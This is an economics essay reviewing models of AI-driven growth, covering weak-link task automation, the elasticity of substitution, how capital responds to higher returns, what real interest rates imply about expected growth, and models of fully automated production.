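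Official statistics include TFP growth and the capital share, but no agency measures how many tasks machines do. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti also have data on agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and on computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017.

Researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far each had been automated at various dates. By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975 and 81 percent in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

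When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that are left. Since tasks are complements, this makes labour more productive even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, the effect equals the automation rate divided by 0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Labour productivity in the model grew by 2.3 percent a year, so concentrating on fewer tasks accounts for all of it, and baseline growth, the rate at which people got better at their tasks, was about −0.1 percent. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people for TFP to grow as it did.

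The statistics show little improvement in people partly because they already remove the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti ask how today's college graduates would compare with those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices if nobody had a computer. Today's graduates would probably not be much better.

The calculation gives a minimum for the machines' lead if the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

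They then imagine that machines had taken over no new tasks after some starting year but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. If this freeze had begun in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. The products of the automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and better machines would have hardly raised output. This is Baumol's cost disease again. The estimate probably overstates the loss somewhat, because inventors who could not automate new tasks would have worked on something else.

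| Sector | Machines' lead over people (points per year) | Their lead if automation was half as fast | TFP growth lost in the freeze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Computers | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |

The freeze starts in 1950 for private business and agriculture but only in 1987 for the other sectors, which is the main reason private business loses so much more than most of the sectors within it.

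The most worrying case is the third column, where ChatGPT's automation rates are assumed to be twice the true ones. Machines' minimum lead then almost disappears in private business and turns negative in software. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding figures for lost growth blank. The results also depend on σ. For private business, the loss from the freeze is 57 percent of TFP growth at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen since 1950 under the freeze. In the January draft, which used σ = 0.5, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector. By March, the minimum was about 3 points.

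Jones and Tonetti open their January draft with a disclaimer in which they call the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in the results, and in the March draft they still say that the numbers may change. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a consistent bias. The task list could be one source of bias, since it includes only tasks that already existed in 1950. The printed instructions for motor vehicles also refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

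So 87 percent should be treated as a rough estimate. It is more believable that machines have improved faster than people at many tasks, and that growth would have been slower if machines had never taken on new ones.

### How easily tasks replace one another

No one has measured σ directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which they treat as an upper limit on σ. When wages rise, firms can use more of what machines already make or automate more tasks. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first.

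Most of these estimates are below 1. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. The March draft cites a review of many studies by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues for an average of 0.3, though the January draft cited the same review for a typical value of about 0.5. This evidence favours a σ of 0.5 or less. But as Korinek and colleagues noted, some estimates of the elasticity between tasks are above 1, and an upper limit doesn't show how far below it the true value lies.

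The history of computing is a separate check, but the transistor comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else were exactly 1, and computers always earned 3.5 percent of income, a 100-million-fold increase in computing power would have multiplied output by only 1.9. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies output by 2.7 over fifty years, so an elasticity of 1 would not have made growth impossibly high.

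The share of income that goes to computers is more informative, because it should stay constant if the elasticity is 1 and fall if it is lower. The share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Business investment in computer equipment and software is also modest for something so widely used, peaking at around 4 percent of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

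Still, the rise in the 1990s shows that new uses can outpace falling prices for several years. AI may be in a similar phase. The price of AI models' output has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis listed in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. Total spending on AI has grown anyway because people have found many more uses for it. AI's share of income may not keep rising once those uses are familiar.

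### If AI takes over the remaining tasks too

All these estimates come from economies in which people still did much of the work. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. In the formula, s would approach 1, and the gain would grow without limit at any value of σ. A low σ would only delay the gain until machines can do nearly everything.

Jones would accept much of this. He says growth could explode, "but slowly", and in some of his simulations with Tonetti, machines eventually do everything. He and Bayesian Investor disagree about timing. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any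 of these tasks that growth requires, and expects GDP to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

This forecast relies on general-purpose robots arriving by the end of the decade. The main evidence is from the research organisation METR, which has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been rising quickly. Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. It may, but robots also need hardware, and mistakes in the physical world can be expensive. Self-driving cars suggest that progress could be slower. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since driverless vehicles raced in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

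Bayesian Investor's criticism of the data is stronger. Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Their historical automation rate comes from single-purpose machines. A system that can learn many different tasks might take them over much faster, and the record since 1950 can't rule that out.

Tasks such as dementia care or professional sport matter for GDP growth because it weights each product by how much people spend on it. If 90 percent of spending went on services growing by 1 percent a year and 10 percent on machine-made goods growing by 30 percent, GDP would grow by only 3.9 percent. Bayesian Investor suggests that such tasks may not matter, because industry can expand without them. GDP could grow much faster if the economy put a large part of its income into building more machines.

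Things other than human tasks can also be weak links. Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and the slow pace of organisational and political change. For example, a company with an excellent AI lawyer may still wait months for a court date.

### Fast growth from partial automation

Even a limited gain can mean very fast growth if it arrives quickly. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, argues that automating many tasks within about ten years could make growth surge even if people remained essential for the rest. Epoch AI defines explosive growth as around 30 percent a year or more, and gives it about even odds of happening this century.

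The table below uses the weak-link model to test the first claim. It assumes that labour earns two thirds of income, that AI does the automated work perfectly, that displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks, and that capital grows as it would have without AI. The figures are annual GDP growth, including the usual 2 percent.

| Human work automated | σ = 0.3, over 10 years | σ = 0.3, over 20 years | σ = 0.5, over 10 years | σ = 0.5, over 20 years |
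| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 6.1% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Three quarters | 6.8% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Nine tenths | 6.9% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.7% |

Epoch AI is right that weak links do not rule out years of unusually fast growth. Even the lowest figure in the table is twice the normal rate. But none of the figures is close to 30 percent, even assuming, generously, that every firm adopts AI on schedule and every displaced worker finds equally productive work. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. If the gain from automating half of human work were spread over fifty years, it would add only 0.8 percentage points a year to growth at σ = 0.3.

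Epoch AI also argues that automating the last tasks would raise output significantly, which seems inconsistent with the table. Increasing the automated share from three quarters to nine tenths adds little, especially at σ = 0.3, because capital has not kept up. AI does nearly all the work that people used to do, but there are no more trucks, power stations or factory machines than before, so the tasks these perform now limit output. In this calculation, automating every human task would multiply GDP by only 3 at σ = 0.5, and by 1.6 at σ = 0.3.

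Epoch AI's argument holds if machines are plentiful. Only the human tasks then limit output, and each time their number halves, twice as many people can work on each one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each halving multiplies output by 2.7 at σ = 0.3 and by 4 at σ = 0.5, so cutting the share of tasks that need people from 2 percent to 1 percent raises output by the same factor as cutting it from 100 percent to 50. If a quarter of all tasks stay with people, which is Epoch AI's own example of what could block explosive growth, only two halvings are possible. How much of this gain an economy could get within a decade depends on how fast it can build the machines.

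## How higher returns draw in more capital

How fast an economy adds capital depends largely on the return on capital. When AI automates a task, firms need more capital and less labour to do it. Capital is scarce at first, so its return rises. The higher return leads people to save more or foreigners to invest more. The capital stock then grows, and the return falls at least part of the way back. The new capital also raises output, and part of that output goes into still more capital.

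### The long-run multiplier

The multiplier behind balanced growth also applies to a one-time gain. If AI raises TFP by 3 percent and capital earns 40 percent of income, output immediately rises by 3 percent. With a constant investment share, capital eventually grows by 3 percent too, which adds 1.2 percent to output (0.4 × 3), then another 0.48 percent, and so on. The total is

3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5 percent

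or the TFP gain divided by the labour share.

The last 2 percent arrives slowly. If depreciation is 5 percent, growth is 2 percent and the investment share is fixed, about 4 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, so half the gap remains after sixteen years. Higher saving or foreign investment would close it faster.

Automation raises GDP by more than this, because it also makes production more capital-intensive. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, split the long-run effect into two parts:

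GDP gain = (TFP gain ÷ labour share) + (capital share ÷ labour share) × rise in the capital-output ratio

In the middle one of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent by 2030. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, the capital stock would be 18 percent larger than without AI and GDP 10 percent larger. The capital-output ratio would rise by about 7.5 percent, which would add two thirds of that, or about 5 percent, to GDP. The TFP gain and its ordinary multiplier would add the other 5 percent.

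### How much more people save

In the simplest growth models, households behave like families that live forever. When the return to capital rises above the level that compensates them for waiting, they save more until it falls back to that level. Automation therefore has no lasting effect on the return to capital, and workers eventually receive the whole productivity gain.

Moll and colleagues think this is too extreme. In their model, households sometimes lose their wealth, for example because someone dies without leaving it to the next generation or because a business becomes obsolete. Other people have to rebuild that wealth out of their wages, and they do so only if the return is high enough. This gives

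return to capital = ρ + p × γ × capital's share of net income

where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, p is the chance of losing one's wealth in a given year, and γ measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption. Automation increases capital's share of income, so it permanently raises the return.

Moll and colleagues illustrate this with US data from 1980 to 2014, when capital's share of income rose from 34.5 to 43 percent. If automation caused the whole rise and cut the cost of each automated task by 30 percent, it raised total factor productivity by only 2.5 percent. In the model, output still rises by 11 percent and the capital-output ratio by 15 percent, while the return to capital rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. If the return had stayed constant, the capital-output ratio would have risen by 25 percent. The average wage ends up 1 percent lower than without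 automation, because the owners of capital receive more than the whole productivity gain. The example probably overstates automation's role, since Moll and colleagues acknowledge that other forces, such as higher profit margins, also reduced labour's share.

The elasticity of capital supply measures how much more capital people provide when it earns more. In this example, the capital stock grows by roughly half for each percentage point added to the return, but only after decades. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in 2030, so they use half that elasticity. They assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent when the rental rate (the return plus depreciation) rises by 1 percent, which means that an extra percentage point of return increases the capital stock by about 26 percent.

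### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The scenarios apply the task model from the earlier sections to the US economy, month by month. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Each scenario assumes how fast AI improves and spreads, and the model calculates the resulting paths of GDP, capital, wages and unemployment. The scenarios are not assigned probabilities.

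All three start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026. The first is that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks, based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work. This figure is cautious because the data come from late 2025 and tasks where Claude only assists count half. The second is an assumption that people use AI for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. About 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks. Multiplying 14 percent by 10 percent gives 1.4 percent of all work.

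| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each instance | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
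| New labour tasks per automated task | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The scenarios already differ in how productive AI is today (first column). The estimated gains come from workplace trials and leading firms. A study of conversations with Claude estimated a much larger increase in productivity, about fivefold, which none of the scenarios reaches.

Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for work, often in the other group, and the authors assume that this is harder in the more extreme scenarios. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, closing half of the gap to the level that would employ everyone in a year. The results for the start of 2030 are:

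| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Net return to capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
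| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice in GDP statistics. In the substantial scenario, GDP would grow faster in 2029 than in any year of the 1990s boom, when growth peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. The substantial scenario's results are also close to those implied by the public's expectations for AI. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities, use and effects on work, and put each person's answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and growth of 5.3 percent, but the middle half of the estimated gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

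In the extreme scenario, additional capital contributes more to the GDP gain than higher TFP, and unemployment offsets part of both contributions. Capital income is 81 percent higher than without AI, while total labour income is almost unchanged because higher pay in other jobs roughly offsets cognitive workers' losses. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level and still leave everyone else better off than without AI.

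The speed at which cognitive wages adjust affects cognitive workers much more than it affects GDP. If wages adjust immediately, they end up 42 percent lower, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages take about seven years to close half of the gap, they are 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP rises by 37 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second.

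### Why 15 percent growth would not last

The 15.4 percent growth rate comes from a large level effect that arrives very quickly. AI's share of the economy's work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030, and almost half of that increase happens during 2029.

Both the reach of AI and its use follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The ceiling is full use of AI for all cognitive work, or 62 percent of the work people did before. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. If the curves continued, AI would take on another 12 percent of the economy's work during 2030, then 9 percent in 2031, 5 percent in 2032 and about 1 percent in 2034. Growth could stay high for several years, but it would slow once AI had no new work to take over.

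A lasting increase would have to come from somewhere else, such as faster research. In the extreme scenario, the growth rate of the stock of ideas rises only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. This is likely a lower bound, because in the model new ideas do not lead to better AI.

### If capital responds more or less strongly

Korinek and colleagues rerun their two larger scenarios with other elasticities of capital supply. With an elasticity of 1, the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, while with an infinite elasticity, investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual 6.5 percent return.

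| Scenario | Elasticity | GDP | Capital stock | Average wage | Net return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial | 1 | +6.4% | +9.3% | −1.6% | 7.6% |
| Substantial | 3 | +8.3% | +13.8% | +2.1% | 7.0% |
| Substantial | 6 | +9.1% | +15.7% | +3.7% | 6.8% |
| Substantial | Infinite | +10.0% | +18.2% | +5.6% | 6.5% |
| Extreme | 1 | +21.3% | +33.5% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| Extreme | 3 | +32.4% | +56.3% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
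| Extreme | 6 | +37.2% | +67.1% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
| Extreme | Infinite | +43.3% | +82.2% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

The extreme scenario's GDP gain doubles between the weakest response and the strongest. The effect on wages is larger still, and can even change direction. The reason is that workers and owners of capital have to share the productivity gain:

TFP gain = labour share × wage change + capital share × change in the rental rate

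Workers do best when capital is plentiful, even though capital replaces them, because a higher rental rate lowers wages. With a labour share of 0.6, each 1 percent rise in the rental rate reduces wages by about two thirds of a percent. In the worked example for the substantial scenario, wages would rise by 5.5 percent if the rental rate did not change. With an elasticity of 3, the rental rate rises by 4.6 percent and the wage gain shrinks to 1.9 percent.

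Even the weaker responses require a lot of investment. The capital stock is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger takes extra investment worth nearly two years of GDP. Almost all of this would have to happen between mid-2026 and 2030, which works out to around half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter that the economy already invests. With an elasticity of 1, the extreme scenario still requires about 30 percent of GDP a year. The substantial scenario, at the standard elasticity of 3, requires about 13 percent.

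Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because automated cognitive work mainly needs computers, which firms can finance on world markets and install within a year or two. Falling computer prices would also help, since the same spending would buy more capital. But I find it hard to see half of GDP coming from these sources, especially if other countries are having AI booms too. A 32 percent gain by 2030 therefore looks too high to me, even if AI improves as fast as the extreme scenario assumes.

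Other factors missing from the model could also lower the gain. It leaves out recessions, financial crises, political reactions and catastrophic risks, and it does not account for laid-off workers spending less and so reducing demand for other people's work. In the model, displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the same as everyone else there, which probably understates their losses.

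Some omissions cause the model to understate the gains from AI. In the model, AI does not improve robots or physical work, and machines do not get better at the tasks they already did before 2024. The model also excludes the value of what people do with AI at home, though most of that would not count towards GDP anyway.

### Why fast growth can restrain saving

The supply of capital in these scenarios depends on its return but not on how fast people expect to get richer. Korinek and colleagues say that including this link could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it.

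Someone who expects to earn far more in a few years has less reason to save now, and may prefer to borrow. Lenders then have to offer a higher interest rate to persuade people to save. Economists describe this with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the interest rate people would want even if their consumption never changed. Aversion to uneven consumption, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

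With ρ at 1 percent, the rule gives these interest rates:

| Aversion to uneven consumption (γ) | Consumption grows 2% a year | Consumption grows 15% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 31% |

Fast growth and high saving can still occur together if the return on capital is high enough. At a 16 percent return, people with a γ of 1 would choose to consume less now and have their consumption grow by 15 percent a year. But the extreme scenario combines 15 percent GDP growth with a net return of only 8.3 percent. At that return, the same people would choose consumption growth of about 7 percent, so they would consume more now and invest less. Consumption could grow more slowly than GDP while investment was rising, but people would then have to limit their consumption just before becoming much richer.

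A higher required return would also reduce how much capital firms want. In the extreme scenario, capital earns 55 percent of income, and the capital stock is worth about 4.1 years of GDP. If investors demanded a 16 percent return after depreciation and capital's share of income stayed the same, the stock would be worth 2.6 years of GDP. Capital's share would probably rise somewhat, so this estimate overstates the drop.

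A single fast-growing country could avoid part of the problem by borrowing from slower-growing countries, but not if AI sped up growth everywhere. Ageing populations could help more broadly, because people who expect a longer retirement save more. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), advances in AI raise the return to capital, while longer lives lower it.

### Interest rates as a forecast of growth

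If expected growth raises interest rates, interest rates should contain information about expected growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this idea to AI. Its benchmark for transformative AI is a growth rate of 30 percent, which at a γ of 1 would mean a real interest rate of 31 percent. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, since people would see less point in saving. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expected either a boom or a disaster, but a low rate would suggest that they expected neither.

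In the January 2023 post that led to the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time, or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

The paper tests the link between expected growth and real interest rates using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so that their yields are real rates. When forecasters expect 1 percentage point more growth over the next ten years, the 10-year real rate is about 0.6 points higher. Comparing changes over time instead of levels gives an average of 0.53 points. On that estimate, raising expected growth from 2 to 15 percent would add about 7 points to real interest rates, roughly half the increase the Ramsey rule gives when γ is 1.

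That extrapolates far beyond the data. Chow and colleagues limit the effect of outliers by dropping cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so their sample includes nothing like an AI boom. Expected growth explains at most about a quarter of the differences in real rates, and a tenth or less of the changes in them. A separate comparison of real rates with subsequent growth in four countries shows a clear relationship, but the ten- to twenty-year periods overlap heavily.

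### Why rates might stay low anyway

Uncertainty can weaken the link or even reverse it. People save more when they fear that their income might fall, and AI could make some of them much richer while others lose their jobs. For one common kind of uncertainty, Chow and colleagues give the rule as

r = ρ + γg − (γ² ÷ 2) × variance of consumption growth

so that expected growth raises the rate and uncertainty lowers it. Their paper lists other exceptions too. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that benefits everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. And if AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable even as they get richer. The economics blog Marginal Revolution raises a related worry about treating growth as a single quantity: Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects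 that economic growth "is not really one thing".

The return on safe bonds can move differently from the return on business investment. According to Moll and colleagues, the real return on safe bonds in the United States fell by 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, while the return to business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points from 1970 to 2020. In their model, automation widens this gap because investors hold more of their wealth in risky businesses and want to be compensated for the risk.

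In a 2026 paper, Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models AI that can automate most human labour. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20. The fall in interest rates is a serious problem for using bond yields to forecast growth. Even with interest rates near zero, a firm raising money from shareholders would have to offer a return of over 20 percent.

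*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US Treasury yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell similarly. In a simple version of the paper's model, this means that the releases led investors to expect slower growth or to consider extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. Changes in uncertainty do not seem to explain the drop.

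The study covers few releases, and several came within weeks of each other, so the same bond market news could affect the results for more than one. The result also depends on release dates being effectively random. It is some evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but weak evidence about what they expect.

### Real interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote about them. The yield on 10-year US inflation-protected bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. It rose from 2.63 percent on 6 November 2026 to 2.92 percent on 16 November, according to *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026). In early December it was 2.95 percent, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026).

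Longer-term rates have gone up as well. The 30-year Treasury yield was 5.295 percent on 23 November, compared with a low of 4.63 percent in late February and a high of 5.66 percent in early October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). These figures include compensation for inflation. On 2 December, the ordinary 10-year yield was 5.07 percent and the real one was 2.91 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If the gap of about 2.2 points is similar over 30 years, the 30-year real rate is around 3.1 percent. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that the rise in 10-year rates between late February and late September came mostly from real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

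With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, a real interest rate of 2.95 percent corresponds to consumption growth of just under 2 percent per person, which is about normal. Investors who confidently expected 15 percent growth for the next ten years would probably demand much more than 3 percent, unless something like Maresca's mechanism applied.

But a 10-year yield reflects average growth over the whole decade, so a short boom would affect it much less. If AI raised GDP by 8.3 percent and then added nothing more, average growth over ten years would be 0.8 percentage points higher. With a γ between 0.5 and 1, that would add 0.4 to 0.8 points to the 10-year real rate. A GDP gain of 32.4 percent would add 1.4 to 2.8 points. The 10-year real rate has risen about 1.3 points since the end of 2022, but government borrowing and central bank policy also affect it, and nobody knows what it would be without AI.

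## Growth when machines can do all the work

The booms described so far all fade because there are eventually too few people to work with the new machines, and each round of investment adds less output than the last. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, each round would add as much output as the one before. The economy could then keep growing through investment alone, without new inventions or more workers.

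### Output proportional to capital

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses a simple model in which machines do a fraction f of all tasks and people do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, output is

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (A × L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. The fraction f is also the exponent on capital, so doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^f. Output rises by 32 percent if machines do 40 percent of tasks, by 87 percent if they do 90 percent, and by 100 percent if they do everything. At that point output is proportional to capital:

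Y = q × K

Here q is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Economists call this the AK model, because they usually write A instead of q. If a share s of output goes into investment and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

growth = s × q − δ

With depreciation of 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Investment share (s) | Output per unit of capital (q) | Growth per year | Years to double |
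| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.286 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 50% | 0.286 | 9.3% | 8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 7.5% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 4 |

The first row has roughly the investment share and capital-output ratio of the US economy today (a q of 0.286 means that the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output), and gives roughly today's growth rate. Full automation therefore need not speed up growth, but it would make the effect of investing more last. Doubling the investment share today would raise growth only for a while, whereas in the AK model growth would stay at 9.3 percent.

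A q of 0.5 requires a capital stock worth only two years of output. US manufacturing is close to that. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, cites official figures showing that it produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, though the note misprints trillions as billions. But those factories also had human workers, whom an automated factory would need to replace with robots and computers. Latham-Proença knows of no credible estimate of q for an economy that includes all the robots, data centres, power stations and mines it would need to reproduce itself.

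A 50 percent investment share is twice the current US level, but investors would have a strong reason to save. Capital would receive all income, so its return before depreciation would equal q. Even at a q of 0.286, the net return would be about 24 percent, compared with 6.5 percent in Korinek and colleagues' baseline. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, q is 0.5 and depreciation is 10 percent. Households choose to invest 56 percent of output, and the economy grows by 18 percent a year. That result depends on how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If the model set this aversion at 1 instead of 2, households would invest 92 percent of output and the economy would grow by 36 percent a year.

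Latham-Proença interpolates between today's growth rate and the 18 percent benchmark to estimate growth of 12.1 percent if machines take over three quarters of the work people do now, or 7.7 percent if they take over half. Growth could be this fast during a boom but not permanently, because in the production function above, growth from capital alone eventually fades if people keep any fixed share of tasks.

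Growth keeps rising if q rises. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Suppose q starts at 0.5 and grows by 3 percent a year, and a quarter of output is invested. GDP growth, which is the growth of capital plus the growth of q, then starts at 10.5 percent and rises to 14.8 percent after ten years and 20.6 percent after twenty. Better machines raise output directly, and the extra output increases investment, which makes capital grow faster too.

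### When capital and labour are close substitutes

Output can also become nearly proportional to capital while people still work, if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Writing ε for this elasticity and B for the productivity of capital, a standard production function is

Y = [a × (B × K)^((ε−1)/ε) + (1 − a) × L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

With ε above 1, the inner exponents are positive. As capital accumulates, the term for capital grows without limit and labour's term becomes negligible beside it, so output per unit of capital falls towards

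q = a^(ε/(ε−1)) × B

and then stops falling. With ε below 1, the exponents are negative, the term for capital shrinks towards zero, and the supply of labour limits output.

For investment alone to sustain growth, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour must be above 1, and s × q must stay above the depreciation rate, where s is the share of output invested and q is annual output per unit of capital. Suppose capital initially earns 40 percent of income and is worth 3.5 years of output, and depreciation is 5 percent a year. Even if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, q would fall towards 0.114 as capital accumulated, and the economy would eventually have to invest 44 percent of output just to offset depreciation. At an elasticity of 2, q would fall towards 0.046, and even investing all output would not be enough. If the economy invested 25 percent of output at that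 elasticity, capital would have to become more than four times as productive for investment alone to sustain growth.

William Nordhaus combines easy substitution with improving machines. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post, describes a simulation from an early version of his paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), in which the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, but it accelerates slowly, as expected when the elasticity is only a little above 1. With the starting numbers used above, capital would have to become 68 times as productive to sustain growth by itself, which would take about 44 years at that rate.

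Today's elasticity seems to be 1 or lower, but automation can raise it. Once a machine can do a task, it is a perfect substitute for a worker at that task. Korinek and Suh show that if firms learn to automate tasks faster than they can build machines, people and machines end up doing the same tasks. An extra machine is then worth as much as the workers who could do the same work, so a shortage of labour no longer limits the gains from adding capital. The economy can behave as if it were fully automated while many people still have jobs.

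### Wages and the labour share

Trammell and Korinek published an updated version of their review of these models in 2026. They conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth and push the labour share towards zero under almost any standard assumptions. The effect on wages is much less certain:

| Case | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital and labour are close but imperfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Keep accelerating |
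| They are perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Machines reproduce themselves but consumer goods still need people | Keeps accelerating | Uncertain | Keep accelerating |
| Imperfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Rises to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Uncertain |
| Perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Rises to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

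Wages can rise while the labour share collapses. If output increases a hundredfold and the labour share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, workers' total pay increases fivefold. This could happen if people remain a little different from machines, because each worker would then have an enormous amount of capital to work with.

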